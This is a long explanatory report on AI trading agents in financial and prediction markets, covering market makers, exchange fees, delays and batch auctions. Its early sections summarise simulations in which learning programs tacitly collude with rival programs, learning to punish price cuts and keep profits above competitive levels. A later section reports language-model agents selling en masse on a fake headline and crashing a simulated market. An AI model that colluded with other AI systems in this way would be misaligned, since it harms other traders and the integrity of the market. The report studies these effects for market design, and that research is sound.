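The programs use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). Each program keeps a score for every order size in every situation, and adjusts the score according to the profit that follows. The situation includes the last round's price and the share's true value in that round. The program usually picks the size with the best score but sometimes picks one at random, which it does less often over time.

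The programs learned to trade less in two ways. The first works when there is little random trading, so that last round's price shows roughly how much the other program bought. Early on, large orders score best because the other program is ordering at random. Once both programs place large orders, their profits fall, and so do the scores for large orders. By experimenting occasionally, the programs find that small orders earn more after a round in which the price moved only part of the way to the true value. Both settle into small orders, and when the price moves too far they go back to large ones for about two rounds. In the example, a program that places a larger order on its own earns an extra $125 once, then earns $111 less in each of those two rounds.

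Dou and colleagues tested this explanation by shifting the price. The programs did not react to a small shift but traded aggressively after larger ones, by about the same amount regardless of the shift's size. When the programs no longer had access to the last price, their extra profit disappeared.

The second route works when random trading dominates the price, or when market makers set prices mainly by working out what informed traders know, as in Kyle's model. A program then can't tell what its rival did, but it still learns to trade less after bad luck. A large buy order loses a lot of money if random buyers push the price up at the same moment. The program's score for that size then drops so far that it hardly ever tries the size again, and the score stays too low. A lucky large order gets too high a score, but the program keeps using that size until the score comes back down. Dou and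 colleagues call the first route "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

Either way, prices became less informative and liquidity fell as the programs' profits rose further above the competitive level. The effect is modest with only two traders. In the setting with little random trading, the programs made about 10% more than competing traders would, which is three-quarters of the extra profit a perfect cartel would make. In the example, the price would stop at about $51.17 instead of $51.33.

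A larger group of traders has more to gain from colluding but is harder to hold together. If price impact stayed the same, a hundred traders acting as one would earn about 25 times as much as a hundred competitors, but any one of them could earn about 25 times its share of the joint profit for one round by defecting. Dou and colleagues found less collusion as they added traders. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that, with few exceptions, the evidence on collusion by algorithms concerns pairs of firms, while theory and laboratory experiments with people suggest that collusion gets harder as firms are added.

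The programs also learned slowly, needing between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle. Two programs that met in every one of Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts would need about 190 years to play 20 million rounds. Funds can train programs in simulation, but the simulated rivals would have to behave like the real ones. Newer methods learn faster. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, simulated two firms setting product prices and found that their algorithms could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds, or under six months of five-minute contracts. In 36% of the simulations, the algorithms had learned punishments that made a one-round price cut unprofitable. Agents built on language models don't start from nothing, so neither figure is much of a guide to how long they would take.

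Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", asking how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement. The objection is reasonable, especially for the second route, where the programs are simply learning badly. What the behavior is called matters for antitrust law, which looks for communication or shared intent, but it doesn't change how wrong the price is.

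### Makers that don't learn to undercut

Learning programs can also compete poorly as market makers. Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, had two Q-learning programs sell an asset that pays either $4 or nothing, with equal odds. Customers arrive one at a time, get a price from each program, and buy at the lower one if it seems worth paying. They are more likely to buy when the asset will pay $4, so the programs face adverse selection, as in Glosten and Milgrom's model. After a million customers, the programs charged an average of $4.97, compared with a break-even price of $2.68.

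The programs had learned to cover their losses to informed customers, but they hadn't learned to undercut each other. When both charge $5, each makes an average of 30 cents per customer. One that dropped its price to $4.90 would average 59 cents. But the result with any single customer is mostly luck. If the customer who sees $4.90 happens not to buy, the program makes nothing and lowers its score for that price. On average, it tries each price at random only about 90 times before its experiments die out.

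This isn't collusion in the usual sense, because the programs have no record of past prices and so cannot punish a rival for cutting its price.

Markups this large would not occur on a prediction exchange. The programs charged more than the asset could ever pay, and some customers still bought because they had private reasons to trade that were worth several dollars to them. Nobody would pay $1.20 for a contract that pays a dollar. The programs' markup was smaller when customers' private reasons varied less, when some customers were informed and when more market makers took part. On a popular Kalshi contract, a person or a simple program could win customers by quoting a cent less. High markups are more likely on an obscure contract that only two agents quote.

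Colliard and colleagues also found that the programs adjust unevenly. When the asset became riskier, so that informed customers cost the makers more, the programs quickly raised their prices. When it became safer, the programs kept their old prices because the higher profits reinforced them. A wave of informed agents could therefore widen spreads, which might stay wide after the agents left. The makers would remain profitable, but hedgers would pay more to trade.

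### The same mistake at the same moment

Markets cope well with traders who make random mistakes. In a 1993 experiment by Gode and Sunder, described in Aldridge's survey of market design, programs bid at random, subject only to a rule against losing money, and goods went to the traders who valued them most almost as often as when people traded. Mistakes that all traders make together are harder for markets to handle because they don't cancel out.

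Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for how much is left. Let v be the variance of one agent's errors and ρ the average correlation between the errors of two agents. The variance of the average error of N agents is

v × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

Adding agents shrinks only the second term. Averaging over a hundred agents cuts the variance to a hundredth of one agent's if ρ is zero, but only to just over half if ρ is 0.5.

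Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and measured the part of each model's trade that the gap between price and value did not explain. The variance of this part was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over any number of models could not bring it below 0.010. Averaging many such models therefore reduces the variance only about as much as averaging two independent ones. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a similar result from a prediction market, in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

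Ross and colleagues found that more capable models behaved more alike and that sharing a developer made no significant difference, so buying agents from several companies may not help much. However, the 21 pairs they compared came from only seven models, so the evidence is weaker than 21 independent comparisons would be.

They then simulated a market in one asset, whose value started at $100, jumped to $120 and later fell to $90. Language-model traders received an imperfect estimate of the value, other traders bought and sold at random, and a market maker quoted a fixed spread. The larger the share of language models, the closer the price stayed to the value. When all the traders were language models, the average gap between price and value was $1.33 to $2.10, depending on the model. This shows that the models act sensibly when given a good estimate, but the simulation didn't test whether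 they can form one themselves.

In a second version, every trader saw the same eight comments in each round, all saying that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. When the value jumped to $120 and the price was still near $100, an agent that believed the comments would put the value at about $92 to $96 and sell. With only language models trading, the average gap was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. When the comments were mixed and uninformative, the models still beat the random traders, though the price became more volatile as the models' share grew.

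So a larger share of AI agents makes prices more accurate when the information they share is right and less accurate when it is wrong. The second version is an extreme case because the comments never stopped, they told the agents to use the lower estimate, and no informed trader in the market ignored them. A trader who ignored them could have bought something worth $120 for $100.

### One headline, four hundred sellers

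Wang and Saxena included traders of that kind, and one false headline still crashed their simulated market. They first asked language models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google how they would trade a holding of shares under different conditions. All three usually chose to sell everything after a fake report that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was investigating the company. The simulated agents then copied those answers.

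The share in the simulation is always worth $100. Each agent manages 300 shares, reconsiders its position every four minutes and, when it sells, sells them all in one order. Other traders buy 80 shares a second for each dollar that the price is below $100. When the price is volatile, trades move it by up to five times as much.

With 400 agents, about 112,000 shares come up for sale within four minutes, or 470 a second. Buyers will absorb that many only if the price is almost $6 too low. The volatility deepens the drop, and the price falls 9% to 10% on average before recovering within minutes. A seller who spreads 120,000 shares evenly over ten minutes pushes the price down only 2.6%, so the speed of selling matters more than the amount.

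Wang and Saxena count a fall of at least 5% as a crash. With agents that copied DeepSeek's answers, the headline caused a crash in 2% of runs with 100 agents and 30% of runs with 150. The table shows results for more agents and other assumptions.

| Assumption | Runs that crashed, 200 agents | Runs that crashed, 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | 93% | 100% |
| US exchanges' trading pause in force | 92% | 100% |
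| Agents use three different models | 92% | 100% |
| Each agent sells in two orders | 13–17% | 100% |
| Each agent sells in four orders | 0% | 100% |
| Agents follow five different investing styles | 4% | 100% |
| Twice as many buyers | 0% | 100% |
| Each agent has its own cycle of 1 to 10 minutes | 0% | 13% |

Splitting orders helped only by raising the number of agents needed to cause a crash. Varying the agents' timing helped most, but 600 agents on separate cycles still caused a crash in 97% of runs.

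The exchanges' pause did not help because it never started in the main runs. It stops trading when the price stays 5% away from its average over the last five minutes, but that average was falling along with the price. A faster rule, which freezes the agents' orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute, kept the average worst fall to about 1.1%. It acts without waiting for a language model's decision. Stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once losses reach a limit, took the price down by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks because each sale triggered the next.

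The agents also fell for real hoaxes, with one exception. Google's model sold in 96% of cases when shown the 2013 tweet about explosions at the White House with the president's name removed. When the tweet included Barack Obama's name, the model sold in 28% of cases, and most of its other answers identified the hoax. It seems to have remembered the event rather than judged the claim. OpenAI's model nearly always kept its position, usually answering that the report needed confirmation, and prices did not move in a market of such agents.

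In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents were enough. Wang and Saxena point out that this is about 1% of the more than 150,000 agent accounts that Robinhood had reported by September 2026. But those 1,500 agents would all have to hold the same share, use models that react the same way and read the same false report. A thinner market would take fewer agents, and most prediction contracts are much thinner.

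These crashes would distort a price for minutes, which matters little to a newspaper that checks it once a day. The losses fell mainly on the agents' own customers, who sold to the buyers below value. A real market maker would have a harder decision than those buyers, who know the share is worth $100. It would see 400 sell orders and a headline it couldn't yet check. If the headline were true, buying at $95 could lead to a large loss, so a sensible maker would stop trading until it had checked.

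### When makers leave together

A market maker can lose money to traders who know nothing about an asset's value, as long as they can predict other traders' next orders. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, 2026) models a market with a herd of trend followers, who buy after every rise and sell after every fall. Agents that seek only profit find that they make money by joining the herd but not by betting against it, because the herd's next orders tend to push the price further in the same direction. Only market makers take the other side, because they earn a spread for it.

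Suppose a market maker sells to trend-chasing agents after a price rise and buys back one period later. It earns the spread but loses money if the price has kept rising. In Aldridge's example, the spread is worth 0.20 per unit traded, and the expected loss is 0.30 times the chance that a price move continues. Makers break even when that chance is two in three, and the chance rises as more agents chase trends.

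Market makers shorten trends by absorbing some of the trend-chasing traders' orders, so each one makes the market safer for the others. Once trend-chasing money reaches 0.51 in the model's units, market makers stop breaking even. The first to leave makes trends last longer, which increases the losses of those who remain, and soon all of them leave. About 70% of price moves then continue, so a market maker that returned alone would lose money. Market makers return only when trend-chasing money falls below 0.21, almost 60% less than the level at which they stopped breaking even.

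Markets that close are slow to reopen in both Glosten and Milgrom's model and Aldridge's. Private information is the cause in Glosten and Milgrom's model, but nobody has any in Aldridge's. A regulator or exchange that watched only for insiders could therefore miss the problem.

The figures 0.51 and 0.21 depend on values that Aldridge chose for the example. The damage to prices in that example is mild, since the average run of falling prices lengthens only from 3.0 periods to 3.4 when the makers leave. The model assumes that makers close their positions one period later, as makers in stocks and cryptocurrencies often do. It fits prediction exchanges less well, because makers there mostly hold their contracts until settlement. A trend therefore costs them little if the herd is wrong about the outcome, and they can even profit from it, as they did from the Bezos enthusiasts.

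### What live markets show so far

A simulation can show that a mechanism works and which assumptions it needs, but not how often real agents meet those assumptions. There is little evidence from live markets.

Aldridge looked for herding in hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies from March 2024 to February 2026. The variance of price changes over two hours is exactly twice the variance over one hour if each hour's change is unrelated to the last, and more than twice if rises tend to follow rises. Half the ratio of the two-hour variance to the one-hour variance was between 1.010 and 1.017, statistically indistinguishable from 1, so there was no sign of herding overall. The test cannot detect herding that lasts only minutes or identify which trades came from AI agents. The data also end before Robinhood announced its agent accounts.

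The best live evidence on market makers is indirect. Colliard and colleagues cite Brogaard and Garriott (2019), who found that liquidity in Canadian stocks kept improving as more high-frequency makers arrived. This fits the behavior of the learning programs, which needed more than the two makers that are enough for full competition in standard theory. It would also fit other explanations, such as makers having different costs.

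Regulators may miss important differences between markets if they monitor only volatility and trading volume. Aldridge proves that a market of trend followers and a market of traders who bet against trends can have identical volatility and volume. In one example, runs of falling prices last 6.3 periods on average in the first market and 1.2 in the second. To tell the two apart, regulators need to check whether price moves tend to continue, which takes little data when the effect is strong.

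Wang and Saxena report that the Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown. In June, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions about "correlated trading decisions" and "herding behavior" by AI agents at brokers. No regulator appears to have published a measurement of either. The data exist, since brokers that offer agent accounts know which orders come from agents. A regulator could demand records of those orders, as the UK regulator did with the London trading messages.

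## Changing the trading rules to protect market makers

Exchanges decide how quickly a taker can accept an offer, what the taker pays and who may trade. Several changed these rules in 2026 to protect market makers. A rule that stops snipers may not protect market makers from traders who forecast better than they do, and most of these rules also disadvantage ordinary traders in some way.

### Making takers wait

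Aldridge notes that the US stock exchange IEX delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds. This helps market makers only because IEX itself moves some offers when prices change elsewhere, and it does so without the delay. The delay doesn't help a maker trying to cancel an offer before a sniper's order arrives, because it slows both messages equally.

Other exchanges delay only takers' orders. In the earlier example of ten equally fast firms, the maker's cancellation beat its nine rivals' orders one time in ten. If only the rivals' orders are delayed, the maker wins every time and no longer needs the 1-cent half-spread that covered the cost of the races.

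The crypto exchange Kraken adopted this kind of delay in autumn 2026 for perpetual futures, contracts that track an asset's price and never expire. According to Kraken's *Maker Protection*, an order that would accept a standing offer waits up to 100 milliseconds, while cancellations and new standing offers are not delayed. Kraken applied the rule to 171 markets in three stages but exempted the ten most liquid to avoid slowing active takers.

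A delay creates a new problem if takers can cancel while they wait. Suppose a bot sends an order to buy at 52 cents and then watches the news for a quarter of a second. If the contract has become worth 56 cents, the bot lets the order go through, and otherwise it cancels, so the maker sells only when the price is too low. Kraken therefore executes a waiting order even if the taker tries to cancel it. The cancellation removes only any part of the order that would have stayed in the book.

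The main drawback of the delay is that displayed prices become less reliable. A hedger who tries to buy at 52 cents may find that the offer has gone by the time the order arrives. The delay can also protect makers on one exchange partly at the expense of makers elsewhere. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (Adadurov, Airapetian and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a model by Brolley and Cimon in which a delay on one exchange concentrates informed trading on its faster rival.

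Longer delays raise a question of fairness. According to Bloomberg's *Wall Street Gets a 3-Second Head Start Over Retail in Event Bets* (2025), Crypto.com makes customers wait three seconds when they bet on sports, but exempts its market makers. This protects market makers from a bettor who sees a goal before they do, but it also gives professional traders three seconds to change their prices before anyone else's bet goes through.

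### Polymarket's year of changes

Polymarket offers short contracts on whether Bitcoin or another cryptocurrency will rise over the next five or 15 minutes. When Bitcoin jumps on a large crypto exchange, the "up" contract becomes more valuable at once, but offers on Polymarket used to lag. Bots bought at the old price, near 50 cents, and sold moments later. Trading was free, so even a tiny gain was worth taking. Chepkova (2026) reported in *Polymarket Introduces Dynamic Fees to Curb Latency Arbitrage in Short-Term Crypto Markets* that at least one account made thousands of these trades in a month and almost never lost.

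Polymarket has since used fees, delays and a new way of settling the contracts. Most of the dates in this table come from Polymarket's *Changelog*.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| January 5 | Taker fees on 15-minute crypto contracts, partly passed on to makers |
| February | Taker delay of 500 milliseconds reportedly removed |
| March 6 | Fees extended to all new crypto contracts |
| March 30 | Fees extended to most other subjects, but not geopolitics |
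| June 5 | Takers can no longer cancel during a 250-millisecond delay |
| August 7 | Crypto contracts settle on an average price |
| August 17 | Delay on crypto contracts cut to 50 milliseconds |
| September 4 | Delay raised to 150 milliseconds |
| November 20 | New fees, and payments to makers that depend on volume |

The fee is highest for contracts priced at 50 cents, where the bots were most active. Polymarket gave the original peak as 1.56%, and Chepkova gave it as about 3.15% of the price of a 50-cent contract. The figures agree if Polymarket's is a percentage of the contract's possible $1 payout, which makes the fee about 1.6 cents. Chepkova judged that this was more than the bots typically made on a trade.

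The fees also fund rebates for makers. Polymarket gave makers all of the fees for the first few days and then 20%, according to its *Maker Rebates Program*.

The history of the delays is less clear. A report carried by MEXC, another crypto exchange, put the old delay at 500 milliseconds and quoted a trader who had noticed its removal: "No announcement, no changelog, nothing". Polymarket later introduced a 250-millisecond delay on crypto and finance contracts. *Polymarket Locks Taker Orders to Curb Automated Gaming* (2026) describes how takers could at first cancel while they waited, which bots used to probe for offers. Polymarket then changed the delay twice within three weeks without giving a reason in its log, which suggests that it had trouble finding the right length.

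Until August, a single price reading settled each contract, so a trader could try to profit by pushing Bitcoin's price across the threshold at the last moment. Five-minute contracts now use the average price over 60 seconds. To raise that average by $5, a manipulator has to keep Bitcoin $5 higher for the whole minute or $300 higher for one second.

This rule may protect ordinary traders more than makers. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) models a maker who sells to a manipulator without losing money, while the ordinary traders who bought the contract bear the loss. Makers still benefit indirectly if fewer of those traders leave.

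### Did the changes work?

Fees did not drive the bots away. Armani (2026), in *Faster, Shorter, More Automated*, classified takers by how often and at what hours they traded between February 15 and March 15. Bots made up 55% of volume in five-minute contracts and 62% in 15-minute ones. Their average trade was only $6 to $7. Some may have made no money, and some may have relied on something other than speed.

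Weekly volume in 15-minute contracts fell by 45% in mid-February, from $260 million to $143 million, around the time the delay disappeared. Polymarket had just launched five-minute contracts, which traded $258 million in the same week. Armani attributes much of the fall to traders switching to them, so the drop is not clear evidence that makers withdrew.

Polymarket began charging fees at different times for different subjects, so Qin and Yang (2026), in *Polymarket-v1 Database*, could compare markets that had fees with markets that did not yet. Like Bartlett and O'Hara, they measured how one-sided trading was, on a scale from 0 to 1. After Polymarket introduced fees, the measure rose by 0.016 in their main group of markets and by 0.095 in the short up-or-down contracts.

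So trading became more one-sided in the markets that the fees were supposed to protect, possibly because the fees put off casual bettors more than informed ones. However, Qin and Yang claim only the direction and rough size of the effect, and economists dispute what the measure captures. Andersen and Bondarenko, whom Adadurov and colleagues cite, argue that it forecasts trouble mostly because it is linked to how busy trading is.

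Makers earned money on the day of five-minute Bitcoin trading described earlier, when a fee was in place. Without a comparable day from before the fee, this does not show what the fee contributed.

### Fees as a filter for small advantages

A fee can protect market makers from slow, careful forecasters as well as fast bots, because every taker pays it. An agent trades only if its advantage is greater than the half-spread and the fee combined.

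Suppose the half-spread is 2 cents and, of every 100 takers, 60 are uninformed, 30 run agents with a 3-cent advantage and 10 run agents with an 8-cent advantage. The maker earns 120 cents from the uninformed takers and loses 30 cents to the first group of agents and 60 to the second, leaving 30 cents. A taker fee of 1.25 cents makes trading unprofitable for the agents with a 3-cent advantage, so the maker's profit doubles to 60 cents. But if the fee also drives away 15 of the uninformed takers, the maker's profit falls back to 30 cents, and if more than 15 leave, the maker is worse off than without the fee.

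Polymarket's formula is

fee = number of contracts × rate × price × (1 − price)

The rate depends on the subject. The table compares Polymarket's schedules before and since November 20 for a contract priced at 50 cents. All figures are in cents per contract.

| Subject | Taker fee before | Taker fee now | Makers' average rebate before | Largest makers' rebate now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin, 5 and 15 minutes | 1.75 | 1.25 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
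| Other crypto | 1.75 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Elections | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Economics | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Geopolitics | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lower fee lets agents profit from smaller advantages in economic contracts. With a half-spread of 2 cents, an agent with a 4-cent advantage used to earn 0.75 cents a contract after the fee and now earns 1.75 cents. Lower fees may also attract more hedgers, so market makers could still gain if enough hedgers come.

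Small makers lose the most. Under Polymarket's *Maker Rebates* rules, a maker normally has to reach $200,000 of weighted volume in 30 days to receive anything, and the top rate is 15% of the fees its trades generate. The most active takers can get back up to 60% of their own fees, so a bot that trades constantly may pay only 0.5 cents on a Bitcoin contract, while an occasional bettor pays 1.25. The discount makes commercial sense for an exchange that earns its revenue from volume, but it weakens the fee as a filter on the most active takers, where makers need it most.

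Geopolitical contracts have no fee, so market makers get no rebate on them. These include the military bets on which long shots won 52% of the time, the strongest sign of informed trading on the exchange. A fee of about a cent would hardly deter someone who knew about a raid in advance, but it could help compensate makers.

### Trading in batches

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed ending the speed race with frequent batch auctions, which make arrival times irrelevant. The exchange collects orders in secret for a short interval, perhaps a fraction of a second, and then trades them all at one price.

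Suppose these orders for the rate-cut contract arrive during one interval.

| Buyers | Sellers |
|---|---|
| 100 contracts at up to 56 cents | 150 contracts at 48 cents or more |
| 200 at up to 54 | 100 at 51 or more |
| 150 at up to 52 | 200 at 53 or more |
| 300 at up to 49 | 100 at 57 or more |

At 52 cents, buyers want 450 contracts but sellers offer only 250. At 53, buyers want 300 and sellers offer 450. The auction clears at 53, the lowest price at which sellers offer enough to meet demand. All 300 contracts trade at that price, including those whose buyers would have paid 56. Sellers who asked for 48 or 51 sell everything, and those who asked for 53 share the remaining 50 contracts in proportion to their orders.

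Now suppose the offer at 48 cents came from a maker who had missed some news. On an ordinary order book, the fastest sniper would have bought those 150 contracts at 48. In the auction, the maker gets 53 because other buyers also want them. The maker could also have cancelled the offer at any time before the interval ended.

A batch auction protects sellers less against a single trader with a better forecast. If an agent that values the contract at 70 cents adds an order for 250 contracts, the price rises only to 54, and sellers still lose 16 cents on each contract. But if two such agents each bid up to 70 cents for 300 contracts, together they want more than the 550 on offer, so the price rises to 70 and the sellers lose nothing.

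Batch auctions can therefore protect market makers from agents that have reached the same conclusion, as long as the agents compete with one another. In the earlier example of a hundred agents buying a share worth $52, a batch auction would cut the makers' loss from about $20,200 to $396. If the agents had learned to hold back, like the programs in Dou and colleagues' simulations, they would bid less and keep more of the profit.

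Pooling orders may also keep open a market that would close under continuous trading, as Madhavan's result showed. A market maker on an order book may find no price at which the next trade breaks even. In an auction, one price covers many orders at once, so gains on some can offset losses on others, much as they do for Glosten's monopolist. The informed traders still win money from the others.

### What batches cost

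No trade can happen between auctions, so prices take longer to reflect news. Du and Zhu (2017), whose study Aldridge summarizes, worked out how often a market should hold auctions to get contracts to the traders who value them most. Auctions should match the news schedule if there is one, but if news arrives at random, they should be far more frequent than the news so that traders can respond promptly. Fricke and Gerig, cited by Adadurov and colleagues, put the best interval for a typical large US stock at a few seconds.

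Taiwan's stock exchange shortened the gap between auctions from 25 seconds to 5 between 2010 and 2014. Twu and Wang (2018) found that this had mixed effects on price accuracy but improved trading conditions overall. The gains for smaller companies when the exchange dropped the auctions altogether in 2020, described earlier, are evidence against the idea that batch auctions would rescue small prediction markets. But individual investors lost more after that switch, which suggests that the auctions may have protected the least-informed traders while slowing everyone down.

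Another weakness appeared in Europe, where the European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets regulator, found in 2019 that 99.9% of orders in periodic auctions took their price from elsewhere. These auctions could offer cheap trading because ordinary exchanges were still working out the price. A prediction contract listed on only one exchange has no outside price to use.

In Aldridge's own simulation, batch auctions ranked below ordinary exchanges and dark pools (venues that hide their orders). Traders were 52% better off on an ordinary exchange than in batches, largely because batches made urgent traders wait. But the size of the gap depends on Aldridge's settings, and someone hedging against a late ski season can wait an hour without harm.

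Batch auctions seem most useful in prediction markets for scheduled news, such as announcements from central banks, statistics offices and companies. An exchange could stop continuous trading just before a central bank's statement and hold an auction a few minutes later, after people and agents had read it. Market makers would not have to race other traders to react to the news, and a newspaper would wait only minutes for an accurate price. This would not help with a court ruling that could come on any day.

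### Sorting the traders

A maker could charge uninformed takers less if it knew who they were. On an order book it cannot choose whom it trades with, because anyone may accept its offer. In a request-for-quote system, a trader asks one or more makers for a price, and each maker can see who is asking before it answers. US stockbrokers do something similar when they send small investors' orders to wholesalers, trading firms that fill the orders themselves.

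Sorting takers lowers trading costs for those identified as uninformed but raises them for everyone left on the exchange. Suppose eight of every ten takers are uninformed and two have a 20-cent advantage, so makers need a half-spread of 4 cents to break even. A wholesaler then identifies five of the uninformed takers and charges them 1 cent each. Two of the five takers left on the exchange are informed, so makers there need a half-spread of 8 cents. The three uninformed takers who stay, perhaps because nobody vouches for them, pay twice as much as before.

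Battalio and Holden, in work that Adadurov and colleagues review, call this cream-skimming and show that it can last indefinitely. It can also close the exchange. In the earlier illustration, where nobody would pay more than 20 cents above fair value, a market closed once insiders made up more than 11.3% of takers. A market with eight insiders in every 100 takers would stay open, but if a wholesaler took away 40 of the 92 uninformed takers, insiders would make up 13.3% of those remaining and the market would close. The wholesaler would then have no public price to base its own on.

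Traders can sort themselves between venues even when nobody turns orders away. Zhu, in the same review, studied dark pools that match buyers with sellers at the midpoint of the exchange's prices. Informed traders all want the same side, so many of their orders go unmatched, and they go to the exchange instead. Degryse and colleagues found that dark trading raises price impact on the open exchanges.

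AI agents make it harder to sort informed orders from uninformed ones. A small order from a phone app has usually been a sign of an amateur, but Robinhood's customers can now connect agents to their accounts. Battalio and Holden distinguish between features of an order that outsiders can check and those that only the broker knows. Whether an agent placed the order is in the second group. Even if the broker disclosed it, the market maker would not know whether the agent forecasts well or trades at random.

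Adadurov and colleagues calculated what share of informed orders a slow market maker must reject to match the spread of a faster one. They studied four automated pools on the Ethereum blockchain that trade a dollar-backed token for ether, a cryptocurrency. These pools must accept every order, and their prices can stay unchanged for 12 seconds while the price on the exchange Binance moves. If the pools could reprice every second, the expected price move between updates would be 84.5% smaller. A maker that updates every 12 seconds would therefore have to reject at least 84.5% of informed orders to offer as narrow a spread as a one-second maker that accepts every order.

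The figure would be only 71.1% if price changes followed a bell curve, because the typical move would then grow with the square root of time. In fact, the price did not change in 73% of seconds, so the one-second maker was usually up to date. Speed is therefore hard to replace when the danger is old prices. But updating more often doesn't help against a taker with a better forecast, because Binance has no better price to copy. Turning away better forecasters would still protect the maker if it could recognize them.

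### Paying makers to stay

Exchanges can also pay makers to accept losses. Bartlett and O'Hara describe two such schemes at Kalshi. The Market Maker Program covers the designated firms mentioned earlier, which quote both sides in return for lower fees. These firms also get different limits on how much they may hold. Susquehanna was reportedly the first to join. The Liquidity Incentive Program is open to ordinary members but not to those firms. It pays a small fixed sum each day to members whose standing offers improve the book on markets that Kalshi selects. Bartlett and O'Hara consider these payments negligible next to what makers earn from takers who overpay.

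Polymarket has spent more, mostly on markets that already had many bettors. For the US college basketball tournament in March 2026, it offered makers more than $2 million. While a game was being played, it paid makers in the main contract at a rate of $60,000 a day. Makers earned a larger share if their offers were bigger, closer to the midpoint and posted for more of the time. An offer had to stay up for at least 3.5 seconds to count, which forces makers to take some risk because a sniper can easily act in that time.

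Small payments could let market makers in obscure markets tolerate many more informed traders. In the median broad-based market with quotes, which traded 1,263 contracts, a $50 reward would be worth about 4 cents a contract. Added to a 3-cent half-spread, it would raise the share of agents with a 10-cent advantage that makers can tolerate from 30% to about 70%. Paying $50 for each of the roughly one million standalone markets that Kalshi has listed would cost $50 million, less than a tenth of the fees that traders on all prediction markets paid in October 2026.

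That calculation assumes agents would not trade more when there is more to buy. A maker who offers 1,000 contracts to earn a $50 reward could lose $100 to a single agent with a 10-cent advantage. An exchange would have to limit the size of the offers it rewards. The price would then be public and fairly accurate, but few people could trade much at it. That might be enough for a newspaper quoting the price, but not for a business that needs to hedge a large risk.

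### Banning insiders

An insider who knows the outcome of a 50-cent contract has a 50-cent advantage over market makers. Before counting the half-spread, keeping out that insider saves makers as much as keeping out five agents who each have a 10-cent advantage and trade the same amount as the insider. Insider bans are probably the most valuable protection for makers in contracts on one person or company.

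Bartlett and O'Hara report that Kalshi has punished at least two traders for using private information. One was a political candidate who bet on his own race, and another worked for a media company and traded on its unreleased material. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator that oversees Kalshi, issued its first advisory on insider trading in prediction markets in February 2026. Miller (2026) reports in *Polymarket Enhances Integrity Regulations for Prediction Markets* that Polymarket tightened its rules on March 19 for both its crypto-based exchange and its regulated US one.

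The extent of insider trading is uncertain. Mitts and Ofir (2026), whom Bartlett and O'Hara cite, flagged more than 210,000 suspicious account-market pairs with unusual profits of about $143 million, but some of those traders may have been skilled or lucky. Bans on insider trading are also hard to enforce against people like the fraternity members who heard about Jeff Bezos's plans at a party, since none of them worked for him.

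An effective ban on insiders makes liquidity cheaper to provide, but it also makes prices less informative about anything only insiders know. Without the fraternity's trades, the "yes" price would probably have stayed near 70 cents for longer, misleading anyone who relied on it.

Regulators can also remove the contracts that are most open to abuse. CBS News' *Kalshi pauses Trump "mention markets" in response to CFTC order* (2026) reports that the CFTC ordered Kalshi in November to stop offering bets on which words President Trump would say, and that Kalshi paused them. Speechwriters know the answers to such questions, and few outsiders need a price for them. Market makers and most people who read the prices lose little from such a ban.

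### Labelling and limiting agents

The CFTC's steps concern confidential information and the subjects of contracts, not whether software places the orders. On February 4, the agency withdrew its earlier proposal for rules on event contracts, according to Paul, Weiss' *CFTC Chairman Outlines Regulatory Agenda for Prediction Markets and Cryptocurrency* (2026).

An exchange could require agents to identify themselves. If makers could see the label before trading, they could charge agents more, as they would any group that tends to be well informed. But agents that trade well would have the strongest reason to hide, and an owner could avoid the rule by reading the agent's forecast and placing the trade manually. The label would then remain mostly on agents that trade badly, and makers would learn to prefer trading with them.

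Exchanges could also classify accounts by how they behave. Armani counted an account as a heavy bot if it traded more than 10,000 times, over at least 20 days and in at least 20 different hours of the day. That test finds fast traders easily, but it would miss an agent that studies one election for a week and then buys once.

Limits on the number of orders have the same weakness. Makers need many orders to keep their prices current, so a strict limit would hurt them before it hurt a patient forecaster. Polymarket has also been relaxing its limits. In May 2025, an account could place 3,000 orders every ten minutes over a sustained period, and by June 2026 it could place 120,000.

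A limit on total positions would affect patient agents, but only if the exchange knew who owned which account. Kraken handles a similar problem by counting all of a member's subaccounts together toward its cap of 500 waiting orders. On an exchange where anyone can open accounts under new addresses, one owner could run a hundred agents that appear to belong to a hundred people.

### Which rule stops which advantage

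The table applies four rules to takers with different advantages, on a contract priced near 50 cents with a 2-cent half-spread.

| What the taker has | 150-millisecond delay | Auction every minute | 1.25-cent fee | Insider ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A faster feed of the Bitcoin price | Stops it if makers react in time | Stops most of it | Stops gains under 1.25 cents | No effect |
| A court ruling, read in one minute instead of 20 | No effect | Helps if several agents have read it | Little effect | No effect |
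| A 3-cent advantage from public records | No effect | Helps if several agents agree | Stops it | No effect |
| A 10-cent advantage from public records | No effect | Helps if several agents agree | Little effect | No effect |
| A secret | No effect | Little effect | Little effect | Stops those who obey or get caught |

Exchanges have mostly adopted rules that target speed, the easiest advantage to see and slow down. None of the four rules reliably protects a market maker from a lone agent whose research has given it a large advantage. A longer delay would work only if it lasted until the maker had done the same research, which might take hours. For example, an agent that has read Ethiopian election results in Amharic can wait 150 milliseconds, pay 1.25 cents and still buy from a maker who has not read them.

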